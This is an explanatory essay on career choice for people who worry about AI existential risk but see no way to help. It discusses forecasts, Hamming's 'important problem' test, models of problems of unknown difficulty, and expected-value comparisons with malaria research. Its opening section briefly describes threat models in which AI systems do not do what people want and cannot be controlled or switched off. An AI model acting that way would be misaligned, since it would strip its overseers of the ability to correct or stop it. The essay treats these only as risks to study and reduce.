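# AI existential risk or another cause: choosing work and staying motivated when no path to impact is visible

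## What does it mean to see no path to impact?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. Some researchers now consider advanced artificial intelligence as great a risk as these, or greater, and the field of AI safety has grown in response. It includes technical, policy and public work to reduce the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Many people outside the field share this worry. Some of them have looked for a way to help and found none they believed would work, so they must choose between trying anyway and doing good elsewhere.

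The argument for ranking AI so high starts from the leading companies' goal of building systems that match and then surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody yet has a dependable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intended, or to confirm that it does. *It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026), an appeal to followers of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours to move into AI safety, warns that AI companies could end up with models that are smarter than people in every way, that don't do what people want, and that nobody can control or switch off. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists other routes to disaster, including extreme concentration of power, catastrophic misuse, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence without any takeover.

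Part of the urgency comes from companies using AI to build AI. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains this loop, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Once a company hands much of its coding and experiments to its own model, the next, more capable model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

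### How soon?

Informed people disagree enormously about timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most important work.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Its strict definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's forecast for the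 year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures are medians of separate questions.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, reported that its own, much shorter timelines had barely changed. Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This means, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of the two. Less than three months later, the group's timelines had shortened sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that milestone in 2027 if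 nobody deliberately slows progress, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Of their milestones, automating all white-collar work is the closest to the panel's AGI.

Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, had spent 11 weeks going through internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing research. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. Under Kokotajlo's August model, an AI-driven speed-up of the size that Lifland and colleagues now infer had less than a 4% chance.

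Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with the direction of the new forecasts, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

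The panel's dates also have problems. Its members answered in April and May, months before METR's assessment, and they seem to have underestimated the pace of progress on at least one short-range question. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected the record to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one Anthropic model. The two groups differ partly because the panel's definition of AGI requires it to be affordable and on sale, while the AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Those differences might account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for two decades.

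A short timeline also doesn't imply catastrophe. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

Someone choosing a career has to account for this spread. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes from it that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

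### Asking around

Madeleine L (2026) collected advice while "wondering how to enter the AI safety field" and posted it on 29 November as *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*. Most of it came from one-to-one meetings in September at an Oxford conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. One adviser suggested doing things, ideally with other people, which sums up much of the other advice. The reasoning is that newcomers need to change their minds quickly to catch up, and they can't do that until they have some views to change. Madeleine L asks readers to treat all of the advice as possibilities to test.

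That is sound advice for somebody who has already decided to get in, but it is less helpful to a person who doubts that there is anything for her to do there. Her doubt is hard to discuss without a few terms, including personal fit and replaceability, which 80,000 Hours uses to categorize some of its career advice.

A *path to impact* is a believable chain of steps from one person's work to a better outcome. An engineer who writes a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models has one if a company would hold back a model that failed the test. The chain can be long, provided that somebody can name the steps and say why each might work. But a single failed step breaks the chain, so even an excellent test changes nothing if the company would release the model regardless.

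*Marginal contribution* is the difference one more person makes, given everyone already at work. The fifth reviewer of a safety report contributes by catching errors the other four missed, which may add much less than a fifth of the review's total value. A person's marginal contribution can also be more than an equal share, as when they take charge of a team that has money and ideas but nobody to run it.

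*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work in your place. If a laboratory would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good as you, most of what you achieve there would have happened without you.

*Personal fit* is how well a person would do in a job compared with others who might do it. A former parliamentary aide who can write a clear brief overnight may thrive in a policy post that would make a gifted mathematician miserable. Fit and replaceability are connected because the better you are at a job relative to the runner-up, the more is lost if the runner-up gets it.

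*Career capital* means the skills, reputation, contacts and savings that make later work more useful. A civil servant who spends two years on drug regulation learns how agencies decide whether to let a dangerous product onto the market, and could use that knowledge at an AI regulator.

### Four things "I see no path" can mean

Suppose a statistician in the middle of her career works on malaria. She designs trials of bed nets and vaccines, works out how many villages each trial needs, and tells hopeful colleagues when a result is probably noise. Her work does some good, and she knows roughly how: health ministries use the results of well-run trials to decide what to buy. She also follows the news about AI and takes the risk seriously, but she can't think of anything she could add. She tells a friend that she sees no path to impact, and he asks her what she means.

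She may mean that *nobody* has a path. Perhaps the problem is so poorly understood, or the race between companies so far along, that no one's work will change the outcome. That claim doesn't depend on her talents. If it is true, the best people in the field have as much reason to leave as she has to stay out, except perhaps for a few who look for a way to begin.

The claim that no path exists is also hard to establish, particularly from outside, and even very worried people stop short of making it. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost everything) likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably do what they intend). But Mowshowitz concludes that the world needs more time, and Lifland and colleagues call for a pause.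 Buying time is a path, though a narrow one, so a person with no plan for making AI safe can still have some way of improving the odds of a good outcome.

Or she may mean that others have a path and she is the wrong person to take it. Suppose the useful jobs need people who can train neural networks or who understand how a legislature works, and she would do them badly. Then she has a reason to stay out that a colleague may not have, but it applies only to those jobs. 80,000 Hours lists nine AI-focused career paths, including technical research, policy, security, hardware, advocacy and grantmaking, and being a poor engineer is weak evidence about whether she would make a good grantmaker. Fit also changes with training, so timelines matter to her choice. If the forecasting panel is about right, she could take a second degree and still have most of a career ahead of her in the field, but if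 the AI Futures Project is right, the decisive events might come before she graduated.

A third possibility is that a path exists and she could take it, but she hasn't found it. In that case she lacks information, which is a reason to search for as long as what she seems likely to find is worth the effort, but not by itself a reason to leave. People who have spent years in one field usually know little about the openings in another, and she has barely looked. METR's assessment includes work that may suit her. Estimating how much faster progress has become, when the evidence is noisy and the plausible answers run from 1.3 to 3, is at least similar to what she does on malaria trials. But she doesn't know whether anyone needs another statistician for it, or whether a more precise estimate would change any decision.

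Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, thinks that a great many people are in this position. He writes that most of them can't switch to working on the problem full time but aren't powerless, because governments fear public opinion and the public could collectively have an enormous effect, probably larger than that of the AI companies. He grants that each person's effect is modest. So even if he is right about the public's collective effect, the statistician could join in and still be unable to tell what difference she made. She would then have found a path to impact, but would still doubt her marginal contribution.

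Finally, she may see work that she could do well but suspect that it would make matters worse. METR's assessment is an example here too. Someone who produces good evidence about how quickly an AI company is progressing, and why, helps the public and governments see what is coming, but could also help the company's rivals catch up. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company also has commercial motives for keeping such things private, so we can't tell from its explanation how dangerous the details were, but the worry is reasonable.

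If she worries that the work could do harm, being good at it is no comfort, because a more capable person would do more damage. Possible harm is also a stronger reason to refuse a job than pointlessness. Either kind of job keeps her from doing good elsewhere, but a harmful one also leaves the world worse off. Still, this is only a reason to turn down a particular project or employer. She could turn down a post at an AI company and still look for work with a regulator.

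In practice, doubts tend to come mixed together. A rejected application is evidence about one person's fit for one job, as one employer judged it, but it can feel like proof that the whole field is hopeless. When her friend presses her, the statistician says she is fairly sure she would make a poor machine-learning engineer. She is also uneasy about working for an AI company, though she has never tried to spell out why. She is unsure about everything else. So far she has a reason not to retrain as an engineer, but no reason yet to rule out the rest of the field. She isn't obliged to leave malaria research while she finds out, and global health is a serious alternative to AI. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed it among its core problems, despite its emphasis on AI.

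## Does a problem's importance matter if you have no line of attack on it?

A line of attack is a concrete way to start on a problem and have some chance of making progress. The statistician doesn't have one for AI risk so far, and she might wonder whether the size of the risk gives her any reason to work on it. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent 30 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued that a problem's size isn't enough reason to work on it.

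In a 1986 talk called "You and Your Research", Richard Hamming described his lunches with the chemists at Bell Labs. *The Hamming Question*, a 2019 post on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. Hamming began by asking the chemists what the important problems in their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important, and after that he had to find somebody else to eat with. People now call this the Hamming question and often use it to push each other towards bigger problems.

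But Hamming added a warning about the word "important". Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money, yet nobody at Bell Labs worked on them in his time. He said they were "not important problems because we do not have an attack". Applied to the statistician, his reasoning goes like this:

1. You are unlikely to do important work unless you work on an important problem.
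2. A problem is important only if solving it would matter a great deal and there is a reasonable attack on it.
3. The statistician has no reasonable attack on AI risk.
4. So AI risk is not an important problem for her, and if she wants to do important work she should choose something else.

If this is right, then no matter how much worse an AI catastrophe would be than malaria, she can keep working on bed nets and vaccines, where the stakes are large and she knows how to begin.

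The argument depends heavily on its second premise, which is partly a matter of definition. Hamming uses "important" to mean something like "worth working on". In the ordinary sense, plague was an important problem in 1350, even though no physician knew how to stop it. Hamming's definition rests on the empirical claim that effort without a starting point almost never achieves anything. That is surely true of antigravity but may not be true of AI risk.

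### Who lacks the attack?

The argument also applies a claim about a profession to one person. Hamming said that "we" had no attack, while the third premise is about one statistician. Generations of physicists have found no way to begin on antigravity, which is strong evidence that there isn't one yet. But if a malaria researcher finds no way to begin on AI risk after a few evenings of reading, the likely reason is mostly that she hasn't read enough.

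Other people do have things to try, such as writing tests for deceptive behaviour or campaigning for a pause. She may think all of it will fail, but she can't say that nobody knows how to start. To reach Hamming's conclusion, she needs the stronger premise that she has no attack and couldn't get one with reasonable effort, for instance by joining people who have one. She doesn't yet know whether that's true.

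There are also good reasons to leave an important problem alone even when you have a line of attack. Readers of *The Hamming Question* pointed out that when many able people already work on a problem, one more person may do more good on a less important problem that is neglected, or on one that suits her better. One of them added that this shouldn't be used as an excuse. Another reader objected to applying Hamming's question outside science, partly because a neglected scientific problem can usually wait. AI risk, unlike antigravity, may be urgent, so waiting for a line of attack to turn up could do far more harm.

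### What Hamming did with problems he couldn't attack

In *You and your research*, a shorter written version of the talk, Hamming observed that many great scientists keep a list of perhaps 10 to 20 big problems that they can't yet see how to tackle. When they notice something new that seems relevant to one of them, they turn to that problem and solve it before others do. A trivial problem with no attack wouldn't make the list, so importance in the ordinary sense is still a reason to give a problem some attention before anyone can work on it.

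He also praised courage, using Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as his example. Shannon wanted to show that good codes exist for sending messages over a noisy line. Instead of constructing one, he averaged over all random codes and found that the average was close to ideal. Some code must be at least as good as the average, so a good code had to exist, though he couldn't say which one it was. Before he thought of this, Shannon arguably had no reasonable attack.

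Courage can also lead someone to waste a career. Einstein spent most of his later life on a unified theory of physics without getting significant results, and Hamming thought Einstein had either started too early or chosen the wrong problem. Hamming warned against both giving up too soon and persisting forever, but he had no rule for telling which mistake you are making. Whether you were strong-willed or stubborn depends on whether you turn out to be right.

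Hamming's cases are mostly stories about people who succeeded, and he admitted that he had asked only the successful whether greatness was worth the effort. We don't hear about the people who showed the same courage and got nowhere. Even his best example in support of the Hamming question is odd. The chemist Dave McCall thought about the question all summer and told Hamming that he hadn't changed his research, yet he later became head of his department and a member of the National Academy of Engineering.

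### Looking for an attack is part of the work

A newcomer to a mature field can learn its standard lines of attack. Alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what their makers intend, has fewer settled methods than physics or epidemiology, so someone has to come up with new ones. A person who spends six months looking for a line of attack and finds one has done some of the most useful work available, though she may also find nothing.

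*Research Hamming Questions* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, lists questions to answer in writing against a timer. One is what the field would have achieved if it were perfect, and what stands in the way. Another is what the field can't yet measure, since progress in many fields has had to wait for a new measure such as the thermometer or Shannon's entropy.

A researcher who worked through the prompts posted the answers underneath, and many of them are bleak: we don't know what agents are or what alignment means, and our concepts probably aren't on the right track. But the exercise did produce some decisions. The researcher judged one approach, penalising an AI system for its side effects, to be doomed in its current form, and guessed that spending more hours clearing up basic confusions would achieve more than spending them on methods already known to be broken.

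Another reader there worried that, by Hamming's definition, alignment wouldn't count as important if the existing approaches weren't reasonable attacks. One reply was that his scheme doesn't quite fit a field at such an early stage. Another suggestion from the discussion was to pick something that would be easy if you really understood what was going on, and try to do it. You will probably fail, but you will find out what you don't understand.

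Lines of attack can become visible through this kind of work. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* says the alignment problem now "feels easier" to its author, who can see distinct parts, how they fit together, and roughly how each might be solved. That is one person's impression, and a bad plan can produce the same feeling. Still, people who say a problem has no line of attack are often describing their current understanding of it.

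The statistician would get stuck on most of Wentworth's prompts, but measurement is her profession. She doesn't have a line of attack on AI risk yet, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is very uncertain, and she could look for one there.

### Hard parts and streetlights

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth told newcomers to tackle the "Hamming problems" instead of looking for clever ways around them. These are the obstacles that researchers keep running into and have no idea how to get past, such as understanding what goes on inside a neural network. He wrote that if a part of the problem seems pretty solvable, it probably isn't one of the hard parts.

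This is close to the reverse of Hamming's test. Hamming passed over problems that nobody could see how to start on, whereas Wentworth takes not seeing how to start as a sign that you are looking in the right place. He argues that people who avoid the hard parts spend years on ideas that fail and leave the hard parts unsolved. Commenters asked what happens if a hard part is impossible. One suggested trying to prove that it is, because such proofs often show how to reframe the problem. Another thought that researchers should choose the easiest route to safe AI and then work on its hardest necessary step. That is probably the best way to reconcile Wentworth with Hamming, because it allows for an easier route while recognizing that some steps on it may be hard.

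Two years later Wentworth had mostly lost hope that the field would take his advice. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on a scheme in which AI systems debate each other. He produces small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

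Alice has done what Hamming would advise, and Wentworth doesn't blame her. He wants the field to recruit people who can make progress, roughly at the level of someone with a physics doctorate and some research experience. He is more critical of a third newcomer, Carol, who glimpses the core of the same problem, sees no way to attack it within the first few seconds, and flinches back to something easier. The difference matters for anyone who says she sees no attack, because Alice knows she has none after months of work, while Carol has barely looked.

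The selection effect is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be foolish. But Wentworth assumed that most of the field is looking in the wrong place, and he conceded that under his selection model the easy problems could be the right ones. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, which is close to Hamming's own view. Another found much of the post insightful but thought people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without setting out to solve the whole problem.

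Others don't treat Hamming's test as decisive. A commenter on *The Hamming Question* thought that there had never been a reasonable attack on alignment, but that the possible consequences were so great that people had to lower the bar for "reasonable" and try anyway. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, a 2025 guide for people who want to solve the central technical problem, opens by saying that it doesn't especially recommend trying. Its author considers the problem so hard that stopping research towards artificial general intelligence is more important, and thinks that even making humans more intelligent would be a better use of resources. Someone who sees no way to solve the technical problem can therefore still have a way to work on reducing the risk.

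A failed line of attack can also put people off similar ones. After the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling its theoretical approach was doomed, according to a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*. The commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, thought that the approach's broad goals were still necessary and that MIRI had failed partly because of its own faults, including poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research.

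### What is effort worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to give a number instead of the yes or no that Hamming's test gives. His *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) deals with problems whose difficulty we can't guess even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, creating a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values.

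He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. Once total effort reaches *D* the problem is completely solved, and before that it isn't solved at all. We don't know *D*. He suggests that we are really ignorant of it if there is no tenfold range, say from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work, to which we would give more than about a 30% chance of containing it. With beliefs that vague, he argues, it is a fair approximation to treat *D* as equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between *x*, the least effort that might be enough, and *y*, the most that might be necessary. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is then:

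$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\log(z/x)}{\log(y/x)}$$

Only ratios matter here, so each doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success, wherever you start.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next tenfold increase in effort will solve the problem (an illustrative figure, not an estimate for AI). A 1% increase in effort covers log₁₀(1.01), or about 0.0043, of that tenfold range, so it adds about 0.0043 × 20%, or 0.09 percentage points, to the chance of success. Doubling the effort would add about six points.

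That is small, but better than average. A tenfold increase adds 900% to the present effort, so if the 20 points were spread evenly, each additional 1% would contribute about 0.02. The next 1% is worth roughly four times as much because it comes early. Neglected problems therefore score well in the model, since a given amount of work is a larger fraction of a small total.

This calculation works even if nobody can see a solution. Often we can see that a solution isn't close, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that an extra $100 today won't give us fusion today. But he argues that solvable problems usually get solved eventually, so extra work mostly brings the solution forward. In a December 2014 follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, he applied this to fusion with rough numbers. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion once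 fusion works, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The expected benefit came to about $22 for every dollar.

The follow-up agrees with Hamming about hopeless problems. A perpetual motion machine is almost certainly impossible, so extra effort on one is worth almost nothing, and the same is presumably true of time travel. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but we know it can't happen soon, so the equal-chances assumption fails. The follow-up disagrees with Hamming about problems that are plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy, though nobody can see how. Their importance matters even without a line of attack, because it multiplies a small but nonzero chance of success.

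### Where the model fails

The 20% is a guess, and we can't use the model to check it. If it were 2%, the extra 1% of effort would be worth a tenth as much.

The model also treats all effort alike. If people have so far put 10,000 years of work into a problem and the statistician adds ten, she increases the total by 0.1%. With the same 20%, and again with invented figures, she adds about 0.009 percentage points, or one chance in 11,500. This assumes she is as useful as the average person who came before. If she has no idea where to begin, she will probably be less useful than that, at least until she finds a line of attack.

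AI risk probably also has a deadline. Solving fusion a month sooner is valuable whenever it happens, because the world gets an extra month of cheap energy. But a way to control superintelligent AI has to arrive before somebody builds a system that needs it, so a person's impact depends on their share of all the work done by then. If total effort triples before the deadline, work equal to 1% of today's total adds about 0.03 points instead of 0.09.

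Some problems have a long, predictable part that nobody can skip. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a routine one that takes 1,000 units of effort, so less than 1,000 units can't be enough. Alignment might be like this if any solution needed years of testing. In the model, though, a partial solution has no value, whereas a method that made AI systems somewhat safer could still be very valuable.

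The most serious problem for Cotton-Barratt's model is misdirected effort. The model would count Einstein's decades on a unified theory as progress towards the threshold, along with all the work that Wentworth thinks is under the streetlight. If Wentworth is right, the field has put less effort into the real problem than it seems, and well-aimed work is worth more than the formula suggests, but a newcomer with no line of attack is badly placed to identify that work. Effort can also bring the danger closer. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable over the past decade. The model can't represent such harm because it assumes that extra effort can only raise the chance of success.

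## How does a small chance of reducing AI risk compare with a sure, modest contribution elsewhere?

A small chance of success is worth pursuing only if it is better than what a person gives up for it. The statistician would give up malaria research, so she needs to measure both options in the same unit, and deaths averted is the simplest. All figures about her in this section are illustrative.

Suppose she averts 30 deaths in three years of malaria work. If she left, someone else would design the trials, so the 30 must include only deaths that her replacement would not have averted.

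Now suppose that 2,000 people work in AI safety, and that over the same three years they cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point between them. With about 8 billion people alive, that averts 80 million expected deaths, or 40,000 for each person in the field. She is new, and others have probably taken the most obvious work, so say she adds a tenth of the average share, which is 4,000. She may also fail to get a job, or get one that the next candidate would have done just as well. Give her a 10% chance of winning a role in which she beats the next candidate, and treat every other result as worth nothing:

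$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 400$$

That makes the AI work about 13 times as good as the malaria work. But 400 is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability, and in this simple model she will never avert 400 deaths. She has a one in 20 million chance of preventing an extinction that would kill 8 billion people, and otherwise she averts no deaths.

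The malaria work is also less certain than it looks. A trial saves nobody unless a health ministry acts on the result, so her 30 averted deaths might be a one-in-five chance of averting 150. That chance is still far higher than one in 20 million.

### How wrong could the figures be?

None of the AI figures comes from a measurement, so the exact total matters less than how far it could fall before the malaria option becomes better. One way to find out is to change one input, keeping the others fixed, until the two options are equal.

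| Input | Her figure | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk by the whole field | 1 point | 0.075 points |
| Her contribution, compared with the average | 10% | 0.75% |
| Chance of a role in which she beats the next candidate | 10% | 0.75% |
| Deaths averted by three years of malaria work | 30 | 400 |

Any one of these estimates could be too high by a factor of 13 before the answer changed, but several could be too high at once. If the field cuts the risk by 0.4 points, she adds 4% of an average share, and her chance of a useful role is 4%, then the total falls to about 26 deaths prevented and she should stay where she is. Each of those inputs is 40% of the original guess, which is a small error for estimates this uncertain.

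Only the product of the inputs matters, and that product is her overall chance of averting extinction. She breaks even when that chance is 30 in 8 billion, or about one in 267 million. The comparison therefore depends on whether her true chance is closer to one in 20 million or one in a billion, which she can't observe directly. The comparison also assumes that her work can't increase the risk.

The 0.75% break-even chance applies if she gives up malaria work for the full three years whether or not she finds a useful role. Provided her old job stayed open, she could instead spend three months looking and go back if nothing turned up. That would mean about 2.5 fewer deaths averted, and the break-even chance would fall to about 0.07%.

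### Whose lives, and how much of them?

Malaria mostly kills young children, whereas extinction would kill people of every age. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026), a rough calculation posted on LessWrong, assumes that people alive today have about 43 years left on average. A child saved from malaria might gain 58 years. Measured in years of life, the statistician's AI work comes to about 17,000 and the other option to about 1,740, so the AI work is about ten times as good, rather than 13 times.

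Timing makes a bigger difference. In the LessWrong post's most pessimistic case, extinction comes in 30 years, when people alive today would otherwise have had only about ten more years to live on average. Her contribution to preventing it would then save about 4,000 expected years of life, a little over twice the malaria figure. If the catastrophe is distant and a few of the guesses are less generous, malaria work saves more.

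This leaves out everyone born in the meantime and everyone who would live later if humanity survived. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts them cautiously. It assumes 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Those assumptions put about 90 billion people at stake instead of 8 billion. The statistician's 400 becomes 4,500, and her break-even chance of a useful role falls to about one in 1,500.

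People who accept this step usually rely on three premises, which the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson sets out in *The unexpected value of the future*: lives matter equally no matter when people live them, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and an option is better if it has a higher expected value. Together, these premises imply that a small chance of helping people in the far future is better than certain help now, if it would help enough of them.

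Others deny that creating happy people makes the world better, because somebody who never exists doesn't miss anything. 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*, a podcast episode with an Oxford philosopher, notes that on this view we would have no particular reason to be concerned if people simply stopped having children and humanity gradually died out. An AI catastrophe would be different because it would kill people who already exist. Someone who holds this view can therefore reject the 4,500 and still accept the 400.

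### What have other people's estimates found?

The Effective Altruism Forum post is by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing between working on AI safety and starting a business to give away the profits. The student concluded that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone who donates $5.1 million a year to the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, considers most cost-effective. The total over 3.6 working years was $13.6 million, or about 3,400 lives saved at $4,000 each, most of them in future generations. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the number drops to about 300, close to the statistician's 400. Both results come from multiplying different guesses, so their agreement isn't evidence for either.

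The student used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, unrelated to the statistician's break-even figure, and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was actually 25%. Using that figure would make the answer about 33 times as large. The student left the text unchanged, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

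One of the assumptions isn't obviously sceptical. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* assumes that each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk by 5%, the low end of a range that somebody suggested in a forum comment. The student admits that nobody has measured it. A person can believe that catastrophe is likely and still think 5% is far too high.

The student also discounts the value of malaria donations by about a quarter, mostly because powerful AI might soon solve global poverty and save the same children anyway. It would be odd to apply this discount to children who would die before that happens. If a bed net prevents a child's death in 2027, a cure in 2033 would have come too late for that child.

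The low and central estimates in the LessWrong calculation differ by a factor of about 25,000. The low estimate assumes a 1% chance that 20 years of work by 10,000 researchers cuts the risk by 1%, which comes to about one life saved per researcher per year. The central estimate assumes a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers cut it by 5% in five years, which comes to one life saved for every five minutes of work. Different guesses about what the whole field achieves account for a factor of 250. If the low estimate is right, the statistician would avert about three deaths in three years, a tenth as many as she does now.

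At the optimistic end, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calculates that one additional career reduces existential risk by 49 "microdooms", or 49 millionths. The statistician's chance of one in 20 million is a twentieth of a microdoom. Her figure is for three years of work and allows for the chance that she never gets a useful role, but these differences can't explain a gap of almost a thousandfold. The post describes its models as extremely naive, and they assume an existential risk from AI of more than 20%.

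### The case against unproven causes

A sceptic can accept that extinction would be terrible and still distrust every number in this comparison. Rough estimates of how much good a project does have a poor record, even where people can check them. An early estimate for deworming, the mass treatment of children for parasitic worms, was $3.41 per additional year of healthy life. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet behind it, and the corrected figure was $326.43. An error of that size would reduce the statistician's 400 deaths to about four.

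Deworming has at least been tested in trials, but nobody can run a trial of extinction prevention, and people judge poorly when they get no feedback. They also tend to overestimate the chance that a plan with many steps will succeed. If a plan needs ten independent steps to work, and each has a 90% chance, the plan has only about a 35% chance of success. A sceptic would say that working on AI risk is like buying a lottery ticket without knowing the odds, and that it makes sense to choose work with a record of success until somebody has better evidence.

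But uncertainty alone doesn't make an estimate too high. If 400 were equally likely to be 100 times too large or 100 times too small, the average would be about 20,000, which makes the AI work look better. The sceptic has to show that estimates like this tend to be too high. There is good reason to think they do. People notice a cause because somebody's estimate for it came out large, and an estimate is more likely to come out large if it contains a mistake in the cause's favour. This is the strongest reason to lower the 400, but it doesn't establish by how much. Dividing it by more than 13 would be enough to keep her in malaria research.

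### Should anyone act on one chance in 20 million?

Even if the figures were exactly right, many people would refuse to give up 30 lives for a one-in-20-million chance of saving everyone. Philosophers discuss a more extreme version of this choice under the name *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some prize so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure benefit.

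Wilkinson compares two charities. Donating $2,000 to one will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative physics research that has a chance, as small as you like, of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. By expected value, the research is better even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this conclusion intuitively wrong, but he thinks that denying fanaticism is worse.

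One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A gamble that lowers the probability by the same proportion again, but saves vastly more lives if it succeeds, seems better still. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. After about 17 million steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in 20 million.

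One can avoid the conclusion by denying that every step is an improvement, and Wilkinson admits that this might seem a minor concession. He thinks his other arguments are harder to escape. A popular way to avoid fanaticism is to say that extra good counts for less and less as the total grows, so that its value never passes a limit. But then whether the statistician should choose malaria could depend on how much good the world already contains, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

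He gives little weight to the intuition against long shots because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. This weakens the intuition but doesn't show that the opposite is true.

Derek Parfit, whom Wilkinson counts among the few defenders of such verdicts, gave a more practical argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought it a mistake to ignore a small chance when it would affect very many people or when people take it very many times. For example, a component in a nuclear reactor might have a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a disaster. If engineers ignored that chance across many reactors, each with many such components, a disaster would soon follow.

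His reasoning fits AI safety well. In the statistician's example, an average person in the field has a one-in-200,000 chance of averting extinction. If all 2,000 people in the field left because their individual chances were that small, the world would lose a one-in-100 chance of averting extinction, which is not negligible.

The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) takes the other side in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes, with high probability, end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, which rules out Wilkinson's physics research. But the cut-off he suggests for himself is about one in two quadrillion. The statistician's chance is 100 million times larger, so she could accept his rule and his threshold and still choose AI.

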